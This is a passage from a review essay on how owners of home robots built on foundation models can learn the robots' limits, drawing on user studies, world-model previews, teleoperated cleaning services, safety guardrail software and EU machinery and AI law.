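| Ease of use (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.88 | 3.87 |
| Trust in its performance (out of 7) | 4.59 | 4.74 | 4.83 |
| Words per reply | 3.92 | 3.89 | 4.63 |

People in the proactive group enjoyed the conversation more than those in the baseline group, were more willing to use the robot again and spoke to it in longer sentences. The differences in ease of use and trust could be due to chance. When the robot failed to hear them, people in the proactive group repeated themselves, often with visible frustration, while people in the baseline group looked confused and waited.

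The reactive robot did not differ significantly from either of the others. By chance, it misunderstood people more often than the baseline did, seven times against three in a sample of ten conversations per group. It also could explain only the problems it detected, so it gave no explanation when its microphone picked up nothing. Similarly, a home robot that put a cup in the wrong bin without detecting the mistake couldn't explain it afterward, whereas an explanation given in advance doesn't depend on detecting the error.

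Reimann and colleagues measured how people felt and talked, which is weaker evidence than a test of whether they knew what the robot could do. A robot waiter also has only two jobs, so one short introduction covers them. A general-purpose robot can't list everything it might get wrong, and owners would tire of hearing it. In the proactive group, ratings dropped steeply among people who were extremely familiar with social robots, though there were only three. At home, a robot would do better to mention only the limits that matter for the current request.

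### Marking impossible actions

Wang, Kari and Abtahi (2026), in *Explainable OOHRI*, built an augmented-reality system, X-OOHRI, that does this visually. The user wears a headset that overlays graphics on the real room and gives instructions by dragging life-size virtual copies of objects. Suppose the user wants to move a book to another shelf:

1. A white circle marks the book as something the robot can act on, and a circular menu lists the possible actions. Actions that are impossible at the moment appear in grey.
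2. The user drags the virtual book to its new place. If the robot can't put it there, the copy turns red.
3. A label gives the reason, such as "Too high to reach."
4. The menu offers ways round the problem. "Auto" moves whatever is in the way, "Alternative" suggests another object or position, and "Ignore" lets the robot try anyway. The user can also clear the obstacle in person.
5. For the first two options, the headset can preview the solution before the user confirms it. If a basket is blocked, for instance, an animation shows the robot pulling it out, filling it and putting it back.

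To find these limits, a vision-language model estimates each object's size, weight and other properties from pictures of the room. The software then checks whether each object is within the robot's reach, fits the gripper and is light enough to lift.

Fourteen people aged 18 to 25 tried the system with virtual robots. All completed the tasks and agreed that the system helped them understand what the robots could and couldn't do. But only seven later named closed doors among the robot vacuum cleaner's limits, although the tasks had required every participant to open a door for it. Nine mentioned that it couldn't clean under objects. There was no comparison group, so the study can't show that people learned more than they would have from a spoken explanation. Four participants needed extra technical help, and a single step took almost two minutes on average. One participant pointed out that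 moving things a short distance by hand would be quicker, and another thought the system could help people with limited mobility.

Accurate markings can correct a false belief about a robot. Wang, Phatak and colleagues (2025), in *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality*, tested this with 41 people and a robot called Pepper, whose field of view is 54 degrees, less than a third of a person's. Without markings, people judged correctly whether Pepper could see an object 66% of the time. Virtual blocks placed on the table at the edges of Pepper's view raised this to 95%. Another design, which joined the blocks to the robot's eyes with triangular panels, reached 81%. Some people mistook the panels for beams of vision and concluded that Pepper could see objects that were outside its view. The few who were wrong with this design rated their confidence at 6.5 out of 7.

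Reach, grip width and field of view are easy to mark because engineers can calculate them. They can't do this for most of the failures that matter with a robot foundation model. A light bulb that is within reach, fits the gripper and weighs little would pass X-OOHRI's checks, but the robot might still fail to screw it in. When the researchers connected X-OOHRI to a real robot, it succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts at picking things up and putting them down. Owners could easily assume that anything not marked red will work, so the display should distinguish "possible" from "likely to work."

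### Previews of what the robot is about to do

A preview can show the owner a robot's plan in time to change it. X-OOHRI's animations, for example, show which basket the robot plans to move and where. They help the owner catch misunderstandings, but they don't predict whether the basket will slip.

Generated video comes closer to a prediction. *Large Video Planner Enables Generalizable Robot Control* (2025) describes a model that generates a video of a task from a picture of the scene and an instruction. A real robot then carries out the task. 1X does something similar with NEO. According to *From Video to Action*, 1X trained its world model on web video, then on video filmed from a person's viewpoint, and finally on NEO's own recordings. A second network turns the generated video into movements. 1X uses the video to control the robot, but it could also show the clip on the owner's phone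 before NEO moves.

World models tend to show the robot succeeding even when it would fail, because they learn mostly from recordings of successes. *MiraBench* (2026) gives an example in which a robot should fail to lift a milk carton, but the generated video shows a clean lift. The carton looks realistic throughout, so a viewer would have no reason to doubt the clip.

*DreamTrue* (2026) measures how much this matters by comparing generated and simulated outcomes for four vision-language-action models on three two-armed tasks, each in an easy and a hard version. An uncorrected world model often showed grasps succeeding when they had actually failed. By the paper's fitted line, a robot with a true success rate of 10% would appear to succeed about 18% of the time, and one with a true rate of 80% would appear to succeed 82% of the time. The videos therefore overstate success most when the robot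 performs worst. Extra training on what happens when the movements change cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points and almost removed the upward bias.

*PiL-World* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.94 between imagined and real success rates across tasks and versions of a model. This helps a developer choose the better version, but it doesn't show that the imagined rates are accurate, because a world model that added ten points to every success rate would have a perfect correlation. An owner also has to decide about a single attempt, and even an accurate average is little help with that.

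Two changes might make single previews more trustworthy. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) trains a model to react more strongly to movements that lead to failure. This training raised the share of failures the model caught three quarters of the way through an attempt from 53% to 70%, with false alarms in 10% of successes. However, these attempts came from its training data, and a warning that late may not save a vase. *HaWMPO* (2026) adds a network that scores how unreliable each short stretch of generated video is, using the planned movements, the current picture and the first picture. The network is meant to improve robot training, but a household robot could use such a score to withhold a doubtful preview or add a warning to it.

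People can also misread an accurate preview. In *Foresee*, a study without robots, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 24 people generated previews while they painted on a computer, played a game or mixed cocktails. Some previews showed how a wrong step would cause problems later. In the painting task, people with these previews finished correctly more often than people with ordinary augmented-reality instructions. They also did better on a quiz afterwards than people who had only generated video of the steps. But interviews showed that some participants had overlooked explanations they would have valued, or had matched the picture without understanding why it mattered. An owner could do the same with a robot's preview, checking that the vase ends up on the shelf without noticing how close it stands to the edge.

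### Summaries made of chosen moments

To get a general sense of a robot without watching 200 of its past attempts, an owner could watch a policy summary, a small set of clips chosen to show how a robot or program behaves. The best-known method, HIGHLIGHTS, picks the most important moments. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes a moment as important if the chosen action had a big effect on the outcome. When a robot clears a table, for example, letting go of a glass would count as important, unlike crossing an empty floor.

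Most user studies of such summaries have used games and simple simulations. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes two early ones. In the first, people who watched highlights of three programs with different amounts of training could tell which were better. In the second, people who saw critical moments from the video game Pong trusted two programs appropriately.

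The choice of clips strongly affects what people conclude. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two programs of very different ability can look alike if they act similarly in the moments that the method selects as important. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) found that the way people generalise depends on the context. Sometimes people expect the program to repeat what it did in the most similar clip, and sometimes they infer its goal. Their predictions could improve when the researchers chose clips to suit the way they were reasoning.

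Written summaries can do some of this work. Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, turned 50 recorded runs of a program in a grid world into written descriptions and had a language model summarise the patterns. According to one summary, the program avoided moving obstacles well but took needless detours when they were close together. People preferred these summaries to HIGHLIGHTS clips and identified the program from them at least as accurately. For real robots, Walker (2025), in *Making Robot Behaviors Automatically Transparent*, found that summaries of long recordings helped people locate and diagnose failures.

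An owner can't work out a robot's success rate from such clips. Three of six important moments might show a dropped object even if the robot drops things in only 2% of its attempts. The clips are more useful beside the record, where they can show what "failed 3 times in 20" looked like.

### What people learn by teaching

Teaching gives a person a reason to pay attention to how a robot moves. It also reveals errors in the person's beliefs when the robot fails to learn what they thought they had shown it. Without help, though, people are often poor teachers. In experiments with 30 and 36 people, Sena and Howard (2019, *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*) found that guidance and feedback made participants' teaching about 169% to 180% more efficient.

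*Teaching the Teacher* (Moorman, Luebbers and colleagues, March 2026) reported a larger test of live feedback. Forty-eight people taught a robot arm to mix potting soil and to set a table, with up to 40 minutes for each task. They divided each task into skills, such as "scoop sand," moved the arm through each skill once by hand, and then combined the skills into the full task. The researchers split the participants into four groups of 12. Everyone could replay the learned skills on the real arm, and one group had no other feedback. A second group also had a headset that showed an animated arm performing each skill, including on objects in other places. A third also had written comments from a language model on their list of skills and their demonstrations. The fourth had both the headset and the comments.

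The researchers then scored the robot on tasks the participants had taught, on new tasks that used the same skills, and on the taught tasks with the objects moved. The table shows the average share of steps the robot completed.

| Feedback | All tasks | Taught tasks | New tasks | Objects moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay only | 19% | 33% | 18% | 6% |
| Replay and comments | 31% | 46% | 32% | 16% |
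| Replay and headset | 32% | 43% | 28% | 25% |
| All three | 56% | 66% | 57% | 44% |

The combination was significantly better overall than any other condition, though people took longer to teach with it. Comments on the list of skills helped people plan before they touched the robot, and the animation later helped them spot demonstrations that wouldn't work in another place. The language model's comments on the demonstrations did not help, partly because the model misidentified objects, and the researchers dropped these comments from the final system.

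Participants also rated how well they expected the robot to do each task. Moorman and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and compared them with the share of steps the robot completed. The group that received all the feedback made significantly smaller prediction errors than the group that received only the replay, both overall and on the new and rearranged tasks. This looks like evidence that better-informed teachers can predict failures more accurately.

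Another explanation is that some people taught their robots better. If everyone expected their robot to complete about 60% of the steps, people whose robot completed 19% would be off by 41 points, and people whose robot completed 56% by only four. The second group would seem to understand their robots far better, even though both groups made the same prediction. Everyone in this experiment was a teacher, so the experiment can't show whether teaching itself improves prediction. A fairer test would have teachers and non-teachers predict the same robot's attempts.

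Research in which the robot does the teaching provides some indirect evidence. In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) showed people demonstrations, gave them short tests on what the robot would do next, and chose further demonstrations based on what each person had misunderstood. This reduced the regret in their test answers by 43% compared with a baseline. Regret measures how much worse a person's predicted route is than the one the robot would take.

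Showing people mistakes as well did not clearly help in the one small test of the idea. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, taught 39 people how two simulated robots chose their routes across a grid. One group predicted the route, another also explained their reasoning, and the third had to find and correct the error in a wrong route. The groups' predictions did not differ significantly, either immediately or a day later. With only 12 to 14 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Narayan also notes that people's understanding of complicated robot behaviour seems to stop improving at some point, even after several kinds of help.

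These simulated robots followed fixed preferences and never fumbled, so people only had to learn what the robot would choose to do. That is simpler than learning when a robot foundation model will lose its grip on an object.

### When experience misleads

The most serious objection is that owners see few attempts and remember the striking ones. A robot that succeeds 60% of the time has a 22% chance of succeeding in all of its first three attempts. If one of those successes is striking, such as folding a shirt or pouring a glass of wine, the owner may trust the robot with many other tasks. It would help to keep a count of every attempt, including those made while the owner was out, alongside the owner's impressions.

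Experience can also go out of date. Wang, Kari and Abtahi point out that when a robot keeps learning, its users are left with an old picture of its abilities. An owner may spend months learning that the robot is good with jar lids, and then an update may make it better at folding towels but worse with lids. *I Don't Think So* describes a method for summarising the situations in which two programs would act differently. After an update, the owner could watch a few clips of where the old and new programs differ instead of learning the robot's abilities from scratch.

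The third problem is the cost of learning by trial. With the invented numbers from the earlier cost comparison, a success rate of 80% and a failure cost of 50, ten practice attempts would cost 100 in expected failures, and the owner would still know the true rate only roughly. Practice is therefore a poor way to learn whether a robot can handle heirlooms, though it is sensible for towels.

Substitutes reduce the damage but leave out part of what the owner needs to know. A plastic vase survives a fall, but it is lighter than a ceramic one and may be easier to grip. Animated previews break nothing, but the ones in Moorman and colleagues' headset treated every grasp as successful, so they could never show a teacher the arm dropping something.

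### A screen for one request

Suppose an owner says, "Put the vase on the shelf." The table describes a screen that combines these ideas with the record and the robot's own estimate. The robot and all its numbers are invented. The last column gives the evidence from users. This includes an online experiment with 101 people on success rates and failure cases, reported in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

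| Element | What the owner sees | Tested with users? |
|---|---|---|
| Record | "Placed similar objects on a shelf 17 times in 20. The true rate could be 62% to 97%." | The rate, yes, by Sheidlower and colleagues; the range, no |
| Estimate | "About 70% for this vase, which is taller than the objects in the record." | Only with accurate figures in place of a robot's own estimate |
| Likely failure | "I may stop halfway and put the vase back on the table." | Yes, by Sheidlower and colleagues |
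| Worst failure | "I may drop the vase and break it." | No, though some participants asked for it |
| Obstacle | The right half of the shelf in red, with the label "Too narrow for my gripper" | Yes, in the 14-person study of X-OOHRI, without a real robot |
| Preview | A short generated video with the label "Prediction: may not show a failure" | Animations, yes; generated video of a robot's next action, no |
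| Modes | "Work alone," "Work while I watch," "Let me teach you first," "Leave it to me" | Not as a choice based on this information |

The most likely failure and the worst one need separate lines because the losses they cause differ so much. Suppose the robot gives up in 27% of attempts, for a loss of 2, and drops the vase in 3%, for a loss of 500. The expected loss per attempt is 0.54 + 15, or about 15.5, and nearly all of it comes from the drops. A record of 20 attempts could easily include no drops, so to fill in the line for the worst failure, the maker has to consider what could happen to a fragile object at that height.

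The preview carries a warning because generated video tends to show success, and an owner who watches the vase land safely may forget the line about breaking it. Most people who can reach the shelf should choose "Leave it to me." The screen is more useful to someone who can't reach it, who might ask a neighbour to watch, or practise first with a plastic vase.

None of these studies put all the elements on one screen. Walker warns that a badly designed display can be worse than none, for example if it overwhelms people with status information. Participants in the *Foresee* study missed explanations even with fewer things to look at. A first experiment could show some people the whole screen and others only the estimate and the worst failure, then compare which mode they choose for a vase of their own.

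## The view that makers should set the limits and provide the supervision

The screen for the vase works only if somebody at home reads it, understands it and chooses sensibly. That person may be in a hurry or a child. Supporters of maker control think safety should not depend on a household's judgement. They want makers to block tasks that could end badly, build in safeguards that owners can't switch off, and employ trained people to supervise the remaining tasks.

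Makers can see far more attempts than any owner does. If a robot fails seriously once in 1,000 cleaning visits, a household with one visit a week would see a failure about once in 19 years, while a company whose robots make 1,000 visits a week would see one about once a week. The company can also correct the fault in every robot it runs, while a household can use what it learns from an accident only to protect itself.

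Another argument for this view is about responsibility. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine a forklift driver whose truck uses AI to brake before a collision. The system fails to recognise a colleague, and the driver has no warning or record that could explain why. Ståhl and Romani conclude that the people who design, make and deploy such a machine, not the worker, should answer for its risks. The argument is at least as strong at home, where the owner may have had no training.

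### A cleaning service with an operator for every robot

Tau Robotics began sending humanoid robots into San Francisco homes in late July 2026, for $30 an hour. The pilot is open by invitation to 1,000 households, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*. KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* reports that a trained remote operator watches through cameras on the robot's head and wrists throughout the visit and shares control with the AI. Customers don't own the robot or decide how closely to supervise it.

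Alexander Koch, Tau's chief executive, told CBS News that operators mostly direct where the robot vacuums. They also step in when it gets stuck and try to keep it and the residents apart. If something goes wrong, an operator can put the robot into a safety mode, in which it lies down on the floor and effectively shuts down.

The idea of remote help for home robots, which 1X also offers to NEO owners, dates back to at least 2009. That year, MIT Technology Review's *Teleoperated Design Revealed for Assistant Robots* described a cleaning robot that called a remote supervisor for difficult tasks, such as opening a cabinet door.

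Tau also rules out some jobs. The Gadgeteer's *Tau’s $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage* (2026) lists ladders, heavy furniture, biohazards and anything outside the house, and PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* adds anything involving medication or cash. A company can set most of these limits without knowing the robot's success rate, because a failure would be so serious (F in the earlier cost comparison is very large).

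Tau could not base its limits on success rates alone, because it is still learning what its robots can do. "We are not entirely sure ourselves where the limits are," Koch told CBS News. This uncertainty weakens the claim that makers know the system better, at least for a new product. It also strengthens the case for supervision, because if the engineers can't say which chores the robot will fail at, a customer who has it for an hour can't either. Koch expects to phase out the operators around 2028 or 2029. Neither CBS News nor KTVU reports how often the operators take over now, so outsiders can't judge how far the robots are from working alone.

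Households have a small role. They can mark rooms and objects as off limits, and the robot stays out of bedrooms and bathrooms unless they ask for those rooms. An adult must be home for the whole visit but doesn't have to supervise, and anyone present can stop the robot. But The Gadgeteer reports that stopping it costs the customer the $30 unless Tau chooses to refund it. This discourages people from stopping a visit that only looks unsafe. The robot's microphones are also off, so the operator can speak to residents but can't hear them, even if they call out that the cracked jug the robot is reaching for has a loose handle.

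### Guardrails between the model and the motors

A human supervisor's attention can lapse, so some engineers want software to check every plan and movement. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose putting safety software between the foundation model and the motors. They accept that training a model to behave safely improves its usual behaviour, but without separate safety software, nothing outside the model would stop the arm if that training failed in an unfamiliar kitchen.

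They distinguish three kinds of safety:

- Action safety means staying within physical limits, such as those on force and distance from people.
- Decision safety means that an action makes sense in context. A robot that gently places a soft toy on a hot stove may break no physical limit.
- Human-centred safety means that people find the robot predictable and that it does what they want.

The software has a monitoring layer and an intervention layer. The monitoring layer checks the robot's perception, its plans and the commands it sends to its motors. For instance, extra sensors might confirm an object's location while a separate language model checks the plan for mistakes.

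The intervention layer acts on these checks at two points. Before the robot starts, a "decision gate" can reject its plan, and the robot must then make another or ask the user what they meant. During the task, an "action gate" can slow, redirect or stop each movement just before the command reaches the motors. Every command has to pass through this second gate, whatever the foundation model outputs.

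Kim and colleagues give the example of a robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. Their design puts a moving keep-out zone around the child, with a clearance of 1 metre because the pan is hot, rather than the 0.3 metres used when collision is the only risk. If the action gate can keep the pan outside the zone, the robot slows down, changes its route and puts the pan down farther away. It abandons the plan or asks a person only if that isn't possible. A simple rule against hot objects near children would make the robot freeze while holding the pan. Tau's safety mode raises the same difficulty, since a robot that lies down while holding something hot or heavy could create a new danger.

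Several strict checks together can make a robot nearly useless by rejecting too many safe plans. If three independent checks each reject 10% of safe plans, together they reject 27% (1 − 0.9³). Kim and colleagues therefore want the gates to coordinate, so that the decision gate lets a plan through when the action gate can keep it safe.

A checker also needs to fail in different situations from the model it checks. Suppose a robot makes a dangerous plan for one request in 100, and the checker misses 5% of dangerous plans. If their mistakes are unrelated, a dangerous plan gets through once in 2,000 requests. If the checker learned from the same data and misses half of the dangerous plans, one gets through every 200 requests. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this problem can arise because many models share training data. They also warn that a large model may take too long to check a plan.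 They support their design with worked examples rather than experiments, so its effect on accidents at home is unknown.

### Plans that other people can check

Many vision-language-action models turn images directly into movements, without making a plan that a checker could read. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026), a Brown University dissertation, therefore combines learned models with explicit descriptions of goals, actions and their effects.

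One of his systems, LIMP, turns an instruction into conditions that a person can inspect. If the owner says "take the book to the sofa, but stay off the rug," the conditions should include a destination and an area to avoid. If the rug is missing from the list, the owner or a remote supervisor can see that the robot has misunderstood. Another system, PACTS, trains each skill to predict its movements and its effects, such as whether the robot will be holding the book. The robot can use these predictions to monitor its progress and make a new plan when something goes wrong.

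Quartey says that people can assess such behaviour only under the assumptions of the robot's models. For example, a plan to avoid the rug works only if the robot's map shows the rug in the right place.

### Care robots with a limited set of skills

The case for narrow limits is strongest where users are frail. Qiu, Liu and Hao (2026), in *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care*, expect care robots in the near future to act within a limited library of skills and to defer to a person when they are unsure or can't act safely. A feeding robot, for instance, might choose only among tested ways of offering a spoon.

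Most of the robots in their review talk to people and do little physical work, but some already have similar limits. One, which tells patients about osteoarthritis, can use only approved hospital information. Another, a humanoid that talked with older adults, gave a fallback response to 47% of logged inputs because its software could not interpret them with enough confidence. If a robot that dresses or feeds people deferred to a carer that often, it would save the carer little work.

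The 47% figure is unusual mainly because the researchers published it. According to Qiu and colleagues, few studies report failures and near misses, how often the robot hands over to a person, or when a carer should step in. Without this information, a care home can't tell whether a maker has set the limits too loosely or too tightly, or how many staff it needs to answer the robot's requests.

### What European law requires

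Machinery safety has a standard order of priorities. Makers should remove a danger by design if they can, guard against what remains, and warn users only about what is still left. For a home robot, this could mean motors too weak to crush a hand, then a sensor that stops the arm on contact, and finally a warning not to stand close. Certifico's *Essential Health and Safety Requirements* links the European principles to EN ISO 12100, the general standard on reducing risk in machines.

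The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), follows the same order. It requires warnings about risks that remain despite safe design and protective measures, so disclosing what a robot can do comes last. A maker that could fit a better gripper should do so rather than just warn owners that the robot drops hot pans.

The regulation also requires makers to limit the need for people to intervene, and to make any unavoidable intervention easy and safe. The information a person needs to control the machine must not overload them. Instructions for non-professionals must suit what such people can reasonably be expected to know and cover foreseeable misuse. If a fault in an unsupervised machine could endanger people, the machine must give a warning by sound or light.

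These rules apply from 20 January 2027. They exclude household appliances for domestic use that fall under EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment, but the regulation does not define "household appliance." A humanoid that a family buys for housework might count as one. A robot that a cleaning company operates fits the term less well, and a company that builds machines for its own use counts as their manufacturer. A service like Tau's would therefore probably have to follow the regulation if it came to Europe.

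The EU's AI Act (2024) comes closer to requiring the disclosure that owners need. Articles 13 and 14 apply to AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Under Article 13, the instructions must state what the system can and can't do, what accuracy to expect, and which foreseeable circumstances could endanger people. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, overrule it, and stop it in a safe state.

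However, Article 13 addresses professional users, whom the Act calls deployers. A cleaning company would be a deployer, and if it used a high-risk system, it would have to assign competent, trained people to supervise the system. A family using a robot at home is not a deployer, so the Act doesn't require the family to supervise the robot, and Article 13 doesn't require instructions that suit a family.

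In July 2026, the European Union also removed machinery from the products to which these two articles apply directly. The explainer *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* says that the European Commission must instead write the high-risk requirements into the Machinery Regulation. The Commission has until August 2028 to do so, according to Ståhl and Romani, who object to the gap. EUROGIP, a French workplace safety organisation, explains that makers can rely on standards developed under the AI Act in the meantime. Ståhl and Romani respond that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee.

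Other products, including medical devices and radio equipment, remain directly under the AI Act, and the two articles will apply to them from 2 August 2028. Among these products, the articles cover only those that an outside body must assess and in which the AI affects safety. An assessment that deals only with radio interference doesn't count, so a home robot with Wi-Fi could easily fall outside the articles. The articles will apply earlier, from 2 December 2027, to listed uses such as biometric identification, but housework isn't listed.

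| Type of home robot | Machinery Regulation | Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Bought by a family, counts as a household appliance | Does not apply | From 2 August 2028, but only if radio law requires an outside safety assessment |
| Bought by a family, counts as machinery | From 20 January 2027 | Not directly; the Commission has until August 2028 to add equivalent rules |
| Operated in homes by a cleaning company | Probably, from 20 January 2027 | Same as for other machinery |
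| Care robot that counts as a medical device | Can apply in part | From 2 August 2028, if it needs an outside safety assessment |

Technical standards fill in some of the detail. ISO 13482, from 2014, covers personal care robots, including mobile servants that fetch and carry, but it predates robot foundation models. A separate project, ISO 25785-1, covers robots that must actively balance, such as two-legged humanoids, but only in industrial settings. Balance matters because the usual emergency stop cuts the power, and a standing humanoid without power falls over. Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor at Berkeley, told CBS News that these robots are heavy and may thrash around when they try to get up. It is safer for the robot to lie down under control than to fall, if there is time and nobody is underneath.

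None of these European rules covers Tau's visits in San Francisco. The public broadcaster KQED reports that a proposed county resolution in California would require permits for commercial humanoid robots. The resolution's sponsor hopes the permits will also provide data on fires and other safety problems, which would give the public some information that doesn't come from the makers.

### What households give up

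Fixed limits remove some of the reason for having a general-purpose robot. Weave Robotics' Isaac 0 is an extreme case. It stands on a stationary base and only folds laundry, and a remote operator helps it make the last folds neat, according to New Atlas. Even looser limits can affect some people much more than others. Tau's ban on handling medication hardly matters to a healthy adult, but bringing a pillbox may be the most useful thing a robot could do for someone who can't get out of bed.

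Makers can reply that they will relax the limits as evidence accumulates. After about 3,000 attempts at a task without a serious failure, a maker could be 95% confident that such failures happen less than once in 1,000 attempts. A company whose robots did the task in 1,000 homes a week would reach 3,000 attempts in three weeks, while a family whose robot did it once a week would need 58 years. The calculation holds only if the next homes resemble the earlier ones, so the maker would also have to check that its sample included homes with stairs, pets and small children.

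Remote staff are expensive when each watches only one robot. Koch told CBS News that Tau wants to do 1,000 cleanings a week in San Francisco by 2027. If each cleaning takes an hour of an operator's time, that would require 25 people working 40 hours a week, not counting breaks. The Gadgeteer doubts that Tau can keep its price at $30 given the cost of operators, and notes that Gatsby, another San Francisco service, charges $150 a visit.

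One operator could look after several robots, but two robots may then need help at once. Suppose each robot needs help 10% of the time and an operator has five of them. When one needs help, there is a 34% chance that at least one of the other four does too (1 − 0.9⁴). This is acceptable if the robots can safely wait, as they can when wiping a counter, but it is a poor arrangement for robots that carry hot pans.

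The loss of privacy is harder to reduce. Tau's customers can't opt out of recording, and the company trains its models on the video with faces unblurred. KTVU reports that engineers and outside contractors can access the data, as can supervisors and support staff if there is a complaint or a safety problem. Tau keeps the video indefinitely unless the customer asks the company to delete it, and it can't remove what a model has already learned from it. Goldberg points out that the cameras may also capture bills and receipts. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, adds that people may not know whether a remote operator or the AI is controlling the robot. Tau does tell its customers that a person is in control.

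Most of this loss of privacy comes from remote staff and from training on the recordings, and a maker could set limits without either. A robot could check its own force and its distance from people without sending video out of the house. Tau would still have a reason to record, because it hopes to use the footage to train models that work without remote operators. Customers who want more privacy now would slow the development of those models.

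Makers also can't know what is fragile or precious in each home, which is a main reason for letting owners use the robot's record to decide how closely to supervise it. Geekspin's *The Jetsons future is here, robots will clean your home for $150* reports that Gatsby says it will replace anything its robots damage, but a replacement can't make up for a broken heirloom.

This suggests that makers should set the outer limits and owners should choose within them. Makers would decide about dangers that are much the same in every home, such as crushed fingers and fires, which can also hurt visitors who never agreed to the risk. Owners would decide which objects the robot may touch, which rooms a remote operator may see and which chores need watching. Tau's list of off-limits objects is a simple version of this. The guardrail software could also enforce such a list by putting a keep-out zone around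 a cabinet, as it does around a child.

The division works only if owners know what the robot is likely to do within the outer limits. A maker that permits dusting shelves, for example, still has to tell owners how often the robot knocks things off. Tau already collects some of this data, since its service records include anything that went wrong on each visit.

The hardest cases involve risks that fall mainly on the owner. Someone who lives alone and can't lift a saucepan may accept a small chance of a burn in exchange for a hot meal. The maker may have to pay for the injury and doesn't benefit from the meal, so it has a reason to forbid the robot from cooking.

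## Whether informed users rely on the robot appropriately

Publishing a robot's record, or having the robot state its confidence, helps only if owners act sensibly on what they learn. An owner who reads that the robot drops one glass in three should supervise it when it handles glasses but still let it handle towels unsupervised. People who want the robot to decide when to ask for help, or the maker to set the limits, doubt that owners will do this reliably. People who favour letting owners learn by experience expect them to respond more to what they have seen than to what they have read.

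The evidence is hard to interpret because researchers measure three different things: stated trust (a person's rating of the robot), prediction (what the person expects to happen) and delegation (the choice to hand over the task). *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that calibrated trust and appropriate reliance are different ideas, but researchers measure them in largely the same way, often by counting how many times people follow a machine's advice. *Eye-Tracking Characteristics* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2024) notes that questionnaires interrupt the task and capture trust only at single moments, while measures of behaviour depend on the particular task and are hard to apply to others.

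An invented example shows how the three can differ. A robot succeeds at 90% of towel jobs and 40% of jobs with glasses, so its owner should leave it alone with towels and watch it with glasses. The owner then sees an impressive video of the robot setting a table.

| | Before the video | After the video |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust, out of 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Predicted success, averaged over both jobs | 50% | 65% |
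| Towel jobs left to the robot, out of 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Glass jobs left to the robot, out of 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Expected failures with nobody watching | 2.0 | 5.7 |

Trust has risen, and the average prediction now equals the robot's true average of 65%. But the expected number of unwatched failures has nearly tripled. Measuring only trust, or only the average prediction, would make the video look like an improvement.

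### A robot that reported its confidence

In their 2022 experiment, Conlon and colleagues measured what people did as well as what they said. They recruited 155 people online, aged 23 to 77, to get a simulated robot across a grid about 30 squares wide and 7 high. The map showed only obstacles near the robot and areas it had already explored. Participants could switch at any time between driving the robot and letting it drive itself, and they could abort the task. Debris could knock the robot into a neighbouring square when it was driving itself. The task failed if the robot fell into a crater, whoever was driving.

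Participants started each task with 5 points, which counted towards a cash bonus. They lost 5 points for a failure, 3 for aborting, and 0.1 for each move they made by hand. Thirty moves by hand therefore lost them as many points as aborting, so they had a reason to use the automatic mode where it was safe.

Before some tasks, the robot reported its confidence with one of five labels, from "very bad" to "very good." Some participants got accurate labels and others got random ones, and the researchers didn't tell participants which kind they got. The accurate labels came from the outcome score described earlier, based on 100 simulated runs. Some participants had a robot that drove well, and others had one that chose its moves at random half the time. Everyone also did tasks without any report.

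People failed significantly less often with accurate reports than with none. They also aborted more often when the robot gave a report, so some of the improvement may have come from abandoning hopeless tasks. Aborting is sensible when failing would be worse, and at home it would mean doing the job by hand. The effect was modest, with a reported strength of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1 (Cramér's V), though the paper's test statistic and number of tasks imply about 0.15.

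Accurate reports slightly raised participants' ratings of trust in the robot's capability and reliability, but the differences could be due to chance. Good driving raised both ratings by at least one standard deviation. Conlon and colleagues suggest that participants were rating how the robot drove rather than how well it assessed itself. There was also no reason to expect accurate reports to raise trust overall, since a report of "very bad" should lower trust in the robot for that task. The trust ratings alone would therefore understate how useful the reports were.

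People tended to follow the report whether or not it was accurate. With accurate and random reports taken together, they did more of the driving after "bad" or "very bad" than after the other three labels. To measure this, the researchers subtracted the person's moves from the robot's for each task and divided by the total, so 20 moves by the robot and 10 by the person would give 0.33. The paper doesn't show how much harm wrong reports did, because the researchers left the random reports out of their tests on failures and trust.

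This is a serious problem for self-assessment, because robots' estimates are less reliable on unfamiliar tasks. Owners who follow poor estimates as readily as accurate ones will leave the robot unsupervised on some tasks that it then fails. Participants might have learned to ignore the random reports with more practice, but each saw reports in only about four tasks.

A grid world is also much easier for both the robot and the person than a home is. The robot ran its simulations with the correct map and rules. Participants could take over with one click, had nothing else to do, and lost only points when they were wrong. Every task was of the same kind. The experiment is good evidence that untrained people can act on a simple, accurate label, but weak evidence that they would manage a robot well across dozens of chores.

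### Responding to the person's trust

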